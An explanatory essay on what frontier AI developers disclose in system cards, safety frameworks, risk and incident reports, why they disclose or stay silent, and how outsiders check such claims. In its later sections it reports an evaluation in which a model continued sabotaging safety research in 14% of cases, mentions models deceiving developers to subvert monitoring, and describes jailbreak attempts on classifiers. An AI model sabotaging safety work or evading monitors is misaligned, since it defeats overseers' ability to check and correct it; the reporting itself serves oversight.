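# What Frontier AI Developers Disclose and Why: Safety Oversight, Accountability and the Historical Record

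## What is disclosed, to whom, and for which purpose

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Well-known developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models and publish documents describing what the models can do, which dangers they tested for and which safeguards they added. These disclosures were largely voluntary at first. Anthropic has had a policy on extreme risks since 2023, and Google and OpenAI promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on significant new public models. Laws such as California's SB 53 have since made part of this compulsory. Developers also share some information with governments in confidence and keep a great deal internal.

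The developer holds the full test results, the training records, the incident logs and the messages in which its staff argued about them. It also holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), and it can use a model on its own projects before any customer sees it (internal deployment). Outsiders have only the product and some documents. Anthropic acknowledged this gap when it launched the Anthropic Institute, an in-house research group, writing that the institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who joined OpenAI in June 2026, thinks decisions made inside the companies, out of public sight, will matter more than most people realise.

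*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cites an index that gives a rough measure of how much 14 major developers told the public in 2024. The average score was 47% on risks, 31% on what the companies did to reduce those risks, and 15% on the effects of their models once in use. These scores predate SB 53, and today's may well be higher. Developers can disclose only what they have found out, which also helps explain the low score for effects. Bommasani and colleagues point out that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a harm.

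### The documents

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a fairly full schedule of documents to governments. The proposal is not binding, but it is a convenient guide to what each document is for.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards and who decides. The proposal would require the framework to name the corporate officer responsible for it and describe how the company may change it. Anthropic's framework under SB 53 covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them, and sets capability tiers for each. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has written a sample framework for a hypothetical company, based mostly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

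A *system card*, also known by the older name "model card", comes out with a model and reports its capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and the reasons for release. Anthropic would require a card when a developer releases a model for general access that is materially more capable than its predecessors in a dangerous field, or that has materially weaker safeguards. A model used only by the company's own staff would not need one. The *risk report* is meant to fill that gap. Under the proposal, a developer would report every six months on the overall risk from its models, including any internal ones that are substantially riskier than those on sale. The proposal also sets a demanding standard, that someone who reads only the public version should reach about the same conclusion on the level of risk as someone who has seen everything.

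*Incident reports* cover what has already gone wrong. SB 53 lists critical safety incidents that a developer must report to the state. Anthropic's proposal has a different list, which ranges from theft of a model's weights to a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test built to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Under the proposal, a developer would have 15 days to report an incident to a government agency, and the report would be exempt from public-records law. This kind of confidential reporting, in which a government body receives information and does not publish it, would also cover detailed security arrangements.

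Securities filings exist to protect investors. They have become relevant because OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading for the stock market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. An archived record is anything an institution keeps for later readers, whatever its original use.

| Document | What it holds | Reader | Timing | How long it lasts |
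|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model's capabilities, tests, safeguards and reasons for release | Anyone | At release; again after a substantial revision | While the company leaves it online, unless a law or an archive preserves it |
| Safety framework | Rules on risks, thresholds, safeguards and who decides | Anyone, with redactions | Before the releases it governs; revised from time to time | A new version takes the place of the old one, which survives if somebody keeps it |
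| Risk report | Overall risk from the developer's models, some internal ones included | Anyone; external reviewers see the unredacted text | Every six months in Anthropic's 2026 proposal | As for a system card |
| Incident report | What went wrong, and with which model | A government agency; the public if the company also publishes | Within 15 days of discovery in the same proposal | In the agency's files, under the agency's rules |
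| Confidential report to a regulator | Detail too sensitive to publish, such as security arrangements | Officials | On request or at fixed dates | In the agency's files; the public may never see it |
| Securities filing | Business, finances, and risks that matter to investors | Investors, the securities regulator, anyone | Before shares go on sale, then at regular intervals | In the regulator's public database, with no fixed end |
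| Archived record | Memos, messages, drafts, test logs, old versions | Historians, courts, later staff | Often years after the event | While an institution maintains the files and the means to open them |

Tiered disclosure means giving the public, external reviewers and regulators different amounts of detail. An external reviewer is a person or body outside the developer with access to check its models or claims.

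Published safety documents come at the end of a longer process. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, traces how a concern about a capability passes through thresholds, evaluations, safeguard design, internal review and selective disclosure before it appears in a card or report. Each step produces records, but readers of the card see little of them.

### Three purposes

People outside the company have three reasons to want these documents: oversight, accountability and history. Those overseeing safety need to know whether a model is safe now. Those holding the company accountable need to know whether it did what it promised or was obliged to do, and what follows if it did not. Those studying the history need to know what happened and why, but they are harder to serve because they will have questions nobody can yet list.

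Someone checking safety needs technical detail quickly. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes how, for weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had run safety tests on its model. Results published a month late may be accurate, but people have already been using the model for a month. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants companies to disclose new capabilities even earlier, close to the moment they notice them, so that others, most obviously biosecurity officials, have time to prepare.

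Quick disclosure does not help if it lacks detail. Transformer also cites an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for sharing its biological-risk tests of o1-preview but could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. A statement that outsiders tested a model is also of little use without details of the testing. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how long and how deep the testers' access was, whether the developer paid, and whether the testers were free to speak.

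Accountability depends on a fixed standard and on statements that can be attributed to a particular person or organisation. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, shows what happens without them. It compares what AI companies have said with what they did. In one entry, Anthropic says that it will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities, then releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the claim that it "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The entry only paraphrases the first statement, and the seriousness of the apparent contradiction depends on exactly who said what, when, and whether it was a promise or a description of current plans. A dated, signed text would settle much of this, in the company's favour or against it.

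Even a good text is not enough, since someone must also have had the power to act on it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that banks, hospitals and ministries that use frontier AI record who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it, and what the outcome was. The same entries would suit a developer's own decisions, especially the entry on who could have overruled them, because it is hard to know whom to hold responsible for a decision that no one could have overruled.

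Historians want complete, durable records, but published accounts tend to leave out failures. *Symposium* (2026), a proposal for shared records among AI research agents, describes this problem in science, where final papers report the investigation that worked, while negative results and dead ends stay in laboratory notebooks and conversations between colleagues. A system card is also a finished narrative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has raised a similar concern about his own company. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked him what a future history of this period would be most likely to miss, Amodei named the outside world's failure to understand what was happening and the speed of events. He worried that the most consequential decision of all might turn out to be one he made in two minutes before lunch, based on a half-page memo. Current proposals for system cards would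 not capture such a memo.

The California study shows why internal company papers matter. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while they privately funded research that reinforced the link between smoking and disease. We can compare the two because litigation brought the internal papers to light. The study uses them to inform AI policy in California, a purpose nobody had in mind when the papers were filed. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies.

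A record made for one purpose can serve another without extra work. OpenAI's non-profit body must describe its mission in a tax return every year, and the tax authority can use the description to hold the body accountable by judging whether it still deserves its exemption. The software developer Simon Willison has used the same returns for a historical purpose, to trace how the mission statement changed. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and files no such return, but Willison (2026) found its certificates of incorporation from 2021 onwards, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware and shared.

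Losing records can harm both accountability and historical research. *Why digital government records are so hard to preserve* (Melendez, 2026) reports that when historians and a watchdog group sued over White House records in 2026, they warned of an immediate loss of accountability and a permanent gap in the historical record.

The purposes differ in how soon they require disclosure. A file sealed for thirty years can still serve a historian, although it is useless to someone checking a model today. The historian's main demand is therefore a retention duty, an obligation to keep a record for a set time whether or not anyone publishes it.

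### One release, three sets of papers

Suppose a company decides on a Thursday to release a new model the following week.

A person checking safety wants the test results before launch, including failures, along with the test methods, the exact version tested and the safeguards that will be running at launch. They also want any external reviewers' comments, but have little interest in who attended the developer's meetings.

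A regulator or plaintiff needs to know who was in the meeting, which version of the safety framework was in force that day, what threshold it set, what result the company measured against that threshold, and which officer signed. They also need the system card as first published, including any mistakes. Their interest differs slightly from that of a safety researcher, who is best served by the corrected card.

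Historians would want all of that, plus material that seems worthless at the time, such as drafts that someone later toned down, objections that were overruled, chats about a rival's launch date, and any proposal to wait a month and the reasons for rejecting it.

Two releases show how little of this reaches outsiders through planned disclosure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in May 2024 that chief executive Sam Altman had given the board no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, as Lazzaro (2024) reported. This is one participant's account, and records showing whether and when OpenAI notified the board would be better evidence. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. The public knows about the arrangement largely from a staff memo that reached the press. According to Hashim, Altman wrote in the memo that the government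 would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. Assigning responsibility for that release requires looking at two federal offices as well as the company, and an OpenAI system card would be unlikely to explain those offices' reasoning.

### Who names which purpose

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposes a transparency law for the largest developers, to apply at federal, state or international level. The proposal has two stated purposes, public safety and accountability, and its provisions divide fairly neatly between them. For safety, a developer would publish a framework for assessing and reducing the most serious risks, and a system card when it deploys a model. It could redact information that would endanger the public or the model's security. For accountability, it would certify that it follows its own framework, and lying about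 compliance would be illegal. Because such a lie would be a clear legal violation, existing whistleblower protections would apply to employees who report it.

Anthropic gave example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Its 2026 proposal raises the revenue threshold to $500 million and adds a minimum amount of training compute. By then the company no longer considered publication enough, and it now also wants independent evaluation and penalties.

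Bommasani and colleagues list accountability, competition and public trust as purposes of transparency, which they treat only as a means. They add uses specific to governments, which buy AI systems, write policy about them and must decide where to spend a limited enforcement budget. The study discusses safety throughout, but it does not list informing future generations as a purpose, although its argument relies heavily on old corporate documents.

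Anthropic does not give history as a reason for publishing in the 2025 announcement or in the transparency provisions of the 2026 proposal. The 2026 provisions mention "a record", but one intended for governments, evaluators and today's public. *Model reporting and information sharing*, an early Anthropic note on model cards, mentions only transparency and oversight. The closest to a historical provision is a requirement in the 2025 plan, reported by PPC Land, that developers retain their frameworks for at least five years. That is a sensible period for investigations, but very short for historical research. Anthropic has separately promised to preserve the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists, so that it can make them available again. These are the positions of one developer, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI may not share them.

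Google has, however, released the source code of AlexNet for its historical value, though this was not a safety disclosure. AlexNet is the image-recognition network that set off the present approach to AI, and in March 2025 Google gave its code to the Computer History Museum in California for publication and long-term preservation. The museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) calls the code historic and credits a Google team with five years of work on the release. *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the idea came from a curator outside the company, Hansen Hsu, who approached one of AlexNet's creators and cited the code's "historical significance". Five years of negotiation with Google followed. When the code was released, it was about thirteen years old, and its creators had long since published the method.

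## Why a developer discloses without being made to, and why it stops short

Developers published most of the documents described above before any law required them to. Publishing takes staff time, gives critics material and may help rivals. Developers still have several reasons to do it, some of them selfish, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason was decisive.

The most obvious reason to disclose is that customers want it. A business that builds an AI model into its own product takes on part of the model's risk, so it wants to know what the developer trained the model on and how the developer tested it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they tell the public, and the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. IBM advertises on this basis, with the line "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade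 trust". Consumers have less use for a list of data sources, and developers with large consumer businesses scored much lower.

Developers also want officials to think well of them. The EU's Code of Practice encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation they keep for the regulator. Wan and colleagues think some may do so simply to stay on good terms with the regulator.

Publishing early can also shape the law. A company that already writes system cards loses little when a legislature requires everyone to write them, and Anthropic's legislative proposals would require much the same documents that it already publishes. A company might also hope that voluntary reports will persuade legislators not to act. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* describes a week in September 2026 that is consistent with either motive. Anthropic announced that its model Claude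 now "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews it. The company presented the figure as a reason for more scrutiny and as a contribution to the debate on regulation. OpenAI published six previously unreported incidents and a framework for reporting future ones, which it called voluntary because the industry has no common standard. In the same week, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations, and a bill in Congress proposed prison terms of up to 20 years for developers who break a proposed ban on superintelligence.

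Some disclosures mostly help other people. Anthropic publishes threat intelligence reports, which are case studies of people misusing its models. The September 2026 edition includes a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) says Anthropic wants to help governments, security teams and rival developers recognise and stop similar threats, and to give policymakers real cases to work from. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope has it as a client, so both are likely to favour the practice. Still, self-interest alone doesn't easily explain why a company would teach its competitors how to catch abuse.

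Recruitment is probably another reason to disclose. Developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom worry a good deal about the technology. One researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 added to the public debate about slowing AI down. A record of openness ought to help a company hire and keep such people, but this is an inference from the labour market, and there is little direct evidence that any developer publishes for this reason.

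### The Mythos card as advertising

A customer could also read Anthropic's 26% as a boast about what Claude can do. Critics made this charge more forcefully in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published its system card, but said it would not make the model generally available. A small group of organisations got access through Project Glasswing to find and repair weaknesses in important software. The card was 244 pages long, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that it was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not offering commercially.

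Gary Marcus notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation then leapt, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold access to anyone who could pay. Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, likens announcements of this kind to catnip for the technology press. The system card gives these critics some support. In its abstract, Anthropic calls the model its "most capable frontier model to date", reports "a striking leap" in benchmark scores, and mentions a new section on users' experiences with the model, which sounds at least as useful to a buyer as to a regulator. The product page for a later version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, plainly uses the system card as sales material, presenting a table of benchmark scores and sending readers to the card for the methods behind them.

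The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic was responding to a specific danger, since general release would have given anyone with a credit card a large supply of zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) for essentially all software, including every major operating system and browser. He contrasts this with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 out of general caution and which turned out to be harmless. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that cybersecurity experts agree the capabilities matter, although some doubt the most alarming claims.

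Marcus's timeline doesn't settle the question. A company that needed two months to build safeguards would have released the model on the same schedule as one that had been exaggerating, and a valuation can rise for many reasons. Anthropic also gave up sales by withholding the model, since most potential customers could not buy it for those two months. An amendment to the accompanying risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), is harder to explain as publicity. Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic clarified that its staff had red-teamed (deliberately attacked, to look for weaknesses) only one key component of its monitoring system.

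The card helped sell the model, but the evidence does not show that selling was its main purpose. A commercial motive favors disclosing facts that make a model look impressive. That a model can break into every major browser is impressive as well as alarming, so a developer has a business reason to publish it, but it has no such reason to reveal that its monitoring is weak.

### Why silence ought to unravel

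Some economists have long argued that companies will publish even their unimpressive results if they care enough about what outsiders think. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both made this argument in 1981.

Suppose every developer's model has a safety score between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with developers spread evenly along the scale. Each developer knows its own score. It can publish the score for free but cannot lie about it, and it wants outsiders to rate its model as highly as possible. Outsiders know all of this except the unpublished scores.

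If everyone stays silent, a reader can only guess the average, 0.5, for each model. Every developer above 0.5 then gains by publishing. Once they have, the silent ones must be between 0 and 0.5, so the reader's guess for them falls to 0.25, and everyone above 0.25 gains by publishing. The next guess is 0.125. After ten rounds, fewer than one developer in a thousand is still silent, and in the end only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling. If real markets worked this way, the only disclosure law anyone would need is a ban on lying.

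The process stops if publishing brings the developer a loss, which can come from things such as staff time, legal exposure or a hint to competitors. Let *c* be that loss, measured on the same scale as the score, and let *t* be the score at which a developer does equally well by publishing or staying silent. Every developer below *t* stays silent, so the reader's guess for a silent developer is the average of that group, *t*/2. A developer at *t* ends up with *t* − *c* if it publishes and *t*/2 if it does not. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*.

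With *c* = 0.15, only developers scoring above 0.30 publish, and the other 30% of the industry is silent. Readers assign every silent developer a score of 0.15, which is the group's true average. If a developer scoring 0.29 published, it would be left with 0.14 after subtracting *c*, slightly less than the 0.15 it gets by saying nothing. It therefore stays silent even though readers are as suspicious as they should be.

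Ronald Dye described another way for unraveling to fail in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Publishing is free again, but some developers have no results to publish, and outsiders cannot tell who they are. Suppose 75 developers in every 100 have test results. The other 25 are silent because they have nothing to report, and their models are average, at 0.5. Of the 75 with results, those below some score *t* also keep quiet and hope that readers will take them for untested. There are 75*t* of these, with an average of *t*/2. The reader's guess for a silent developer is the average over both groups:

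(25 × 0.5 + 75*t* × *t*/2) ÷ (25 + 75*t*)

A developer with a score of exactly *t* gains nothing either way, so this guess must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives 3*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and the only positive solution is *t* = 1/3. A third of the 75 developers with results, or 25, therefore hide them. Together with the 25 that never tested, they make up half of all developers. Those hiding results have an average score of 1/6, but readers credit them with 1/3 because they can't tell them apart from the developers that never tested.

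Under a duty to test, developers that withhold results can no longer pass as developers that have none. If every developer has results, and everyone knows it, the reader's guess for a silent developer is *t*/2. That equals *t* only when *t* is zero, so unraveling resumes. In this model, a government could bring about publication without ordering it, by making sure that no company could credibly claim to have nothing to publish.

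The duty has to cover nearly everyone, however. Solving the same equation for other shares shows how much cover a few untested developers provide:

| Developers with test results | Those with results stay silent below | All developers who are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

When one developer in a hundred has no test results, ten in a hundred publish none. Requiring companies to test also does not lower the cost of publishing, and it does little good if each company can choose an easy test.

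### Whether readers are suspicious enough

Both calculations assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In each round, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it truthfully or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more cash when the guess was higher, whatever the true number, and receivers earned more when the guess was closer to the truth. Under full unraveling, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would treat silence as a 1.

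People did not play that way. Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected others to do. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those expectations. They hid low numbers because they correctly expected to get away with it.

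Naive readers can lead some developers to stay silent even when publishing is free and every developer has results. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, suppose half of all readers naively assume a silent developer is average, while the other half reason correctly. If developers care about the average opinion, everyone below 1/3 stays silent. If all readers are naive, half of developers stay silent.

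The point about feedback applies fairly well to a bank choosing a model, although the bank has more at stake than a participant in a laboratory game about numbers. Customers seldom learn what a silent developer's tests found. In one case, they did learn what a company had kept from them. When Anthropic released the public versions of Mythos in June 2026, it limited the model's performance on some AI research tasks without telling the affected users. *Behold Mythos!* describes the angry reaction from developers and researchers. Anthropic quickly changed course, and the model now refuses such requests or passes them to a less capable model, notifying the user in either case.

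### How much developers publish in practice

The best measurements come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The 2024 figures cited in the California study come from the index's second edition. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the study, also helps lead the index, so the two are not independent sources.

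For the third edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues used 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern its use after release. The team approached 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on another six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a week to respond to their scores, and the exchanges that followed raised the average by nearly ten points.

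The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but up from 37 in 2023. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Risk indicators met in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 | 100% |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 60% |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 20% |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 40% |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 60% |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 20% |
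| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 | 0% |

The drop of 17 points overstates the change. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. The 2024 edition also covered only companies that had agreed to write a report. The 2025 edition added some that had not, and the reports that the researchers had to compile for them scored about half as high as those that companies wrote.

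Some of the decline is real, though, because companies stopped disclosing particular facts. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI explained how it enforced its usage rules, from automated detection through warnings to bans, but it wrote much less about this in the card for its later model o3. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts the share that agreed to submit a report at 30%, down from 74% a year earlier. One company that declined told the researchers that this type of transparency was not appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses, although the top-scoring company is also such a business.

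Developers disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where the average was 15%. Usage data followed at 25%, computing power at 26% and the effects of models after release at 29%. The risks of publishing explain much of this. Copyright holders are suing several developers over training data, so describing the data could help the plaintiffs. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power might reveal its trade secrets, and Anthropic answered 27 indicators with a standard sentence about proprietary information.

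IBM met every indicator on data and computing power, and Wan and colleagues take the wide spread in scores as a sign that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. That is a fair reading, but IBM may also have had less to lose. It put the total cost of building its model at about $10 million, and the developers whose models are thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about it. The cost *c* is probably higher at the frontier than for IBM.

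Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time of release. Wan and colleagues point out that capability scores help to sell a model, while risk results may help someone to sue. For the other nine companies, a reader often cannot tell whether the company has poor results, good results or none at all, as in Dye's model.

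The large developers also scored close together. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little reward in a high one. Unraveling depends on readers thinking less of a company in the middle than of the one just above it, and hardly anyone seems to read the rankings that closely.

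The index measures what companies publish rather than how safe their models are, so it cannot test the theory's prediction that the silent companies are the less safe ones. It is also getting old. The companies and researchers chose the models in May 2025, and in October 2026 Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the index as in its third edition.

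### Late and missing cards

Averages don't show the cases where a developer published nothing when people most needed information. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, described above, is very close to Dye's model. Staying silent did Google little harm as long as it was possible that the company had no safety results yet.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card is more suspicious in one respect, because OpenAI had published cards for other models and clearly knew how to run the tests. But a company may omit a card because the results were bad or because it considers the model too minor to need one, and readers can't tell which from the omission alone.

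Meta went further with Llama 4, its flagship model of 2025, and released no technical report. Its technical report for the earlier Llama 2 had listed the kinds of dangerous output Meta considered, such as help with crime, hateful content and unqualified medical advice. Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4. Meta did release the model's weights, so outsiders could run their own tests, but they could not learn what Meta itself had found before releasing them.

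## How disclosure lets outsiders check safety

Even when a developer publishes its findings, an outsider has to trace a reassuring claim back to the tests behind it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is a useful example because it contains a claim that Anthropic itself found hard to make. The two models have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone, with extra classifiers (programs that detect risky requests and block or divert them). It offers Mythos 5, which lacks some of those classifiers, only to vetted partners.

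The claim is that Mythos 5 does not cross a threshold that Anthropic calls CB-2, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

### From a test to a sentence

The strongest evidence against this claim came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the six pairs included a specialist in plant disease. An outsider judging such a test needs to know the task, the time allowed, who took part, how the work was graded and exactly which model the teams used. Anthropic is unclear about the model. It writes in one passage that the exercise used the final Mythos 5, and in another that participants in its human trials generally used an earlier version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.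 It expects the two versions to be about equally capable but did not compare them directly.

Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. Readers need to know the number of teams to interpret the result, because the sample is so small. If the model had made all six teams equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. If the specialists had kept an advantage, this would happen less often, but still sometimes. The exercise is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that the specialists lost their advantage, as Anthropic suggests. In another, more reassuring trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario on paper, and every plan had critical gaps.

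Anthropic then had to compare these results with the CB-2 threshold, which a model crosses if it can substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. No test score corresponds to that threshold, though Anthropic does set marks in advance for some automated tests. On one biological design task, which 57 people from the top of the American labour market had also attempted, the first mark was the 75th percentile of the human scores, and Mythos 5 passed it. Passing was not decisive, because Anthropic also weighed the good results against the model's lack of original ideas and its poor judgement, such as carrying out plans in which it had detected flaws. Anthropic also discounted high scores in general, because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

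Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision, after experts have written up their findings and colleagues have commented. An outsider checking this kind of judgement needs the exact wording of the threshold, the evidence on both sides and the job title of the person who decided. Anthropic supplies all three. It would also help to know whether any of those colleagues disagreed.

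Although Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, it gave Fable 5 new classifiers that pass advanced biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. To check a safeguard, outsiders need to know how hard people tried to break it and under what conditions. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to get round cybersecurity classifiers similar to Fable 5's without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks. Anthropic discloses that these classifiers were on Opus 4.8 and that participants could not automate their attacks to any great extent. Without those two details, the result would look much more reassuring than it is.

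Some risk remains after the safeguards, and the developer has to decide whether to accept it. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model, for instance by stealing the weights, although it does not believe such states are currently prioritising this. It describes the overall catastrophic risk from new weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model". To check this, an outsider would need to know about the company's security and foreign governments' intentions, and a public document can reveal little about either. Anthropic released the model before publishing a fuller analysis, which it promised to include in a later risk report.

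Anthropic condenses all of this into two sentences in the executive summary. It writes that Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold, that "this is a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that the unprotected model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The summary is fair, though it omits the possibility of theft.

The summary is less reliable on alignment risk, meaning the risk of serious harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic calls this risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body of the card. Later in the year, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Someone who had read only the June summary would not have noticed any change.

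### What independent readers found

Few people retrace these steps. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, did much of this work. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a comparison with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Michael Riegler's team looked at how open the documents were and how much of them a reader could verify, but did not test the models.

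The team found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because they depend on the company's own test software, on large computing budgets or on settings that customers cannot use. The other companies' cards had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test material during training. But it had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated data.

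A mistake that Anthropic found in its own work shows why reproducibility matters. One of its tests scores a model on how much it speeds up the training of a small language model. The results depended on which processor each run happened to get. When Anthropic repeated the test on fixed hardware, the speedup for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from about 35 times to 51, and the one for Mythos Preview rose from 42 to 61. Anthropic had also printed the wrong score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an earlier card, 16.53 instead of 22.33. A careful reader might have suspected the misprint, because 16.53 was also the published score for Opus 4.5. The processor problem would have been very hard to find without access to the test machines.

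Simula's harshest criticism is that Anthropic reports declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Its main example is that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The figure comes from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave the model a record of work in which it had apparently already begun to sabotage a safety project, then checked whether it would continue. Mythos 5 continued in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for each of two Opus models. It did not sabotage the research when it had no such record to continue. Simula's summary makes the finding sound worse than it was by omitting this distinction.

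Simula is right about the headline, though, because Anthropic does not mention the result in its executive summary. The criticism is weaker on self-harm, another of Simula's examples, because Anthropic acknowledges in the summary that the model got worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Readers sometimes cannot tell which version of a model a result belongs to. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses OpenAI's forty-page card for GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI published safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but software developers connect to dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI did not specify in the card which of these dated versions it tested, so an auditor cannot match the scores to a version that customers use.

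OpenAI has disclosed more than its rivals about whether someone can catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose on this subject. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reported how much reading the chain of thought improves monitoring, which no developer had done before in a standard release. The paper's rankings are rough because two of its authors assigned the scores and defined only the top and bottom of the five-point scale.

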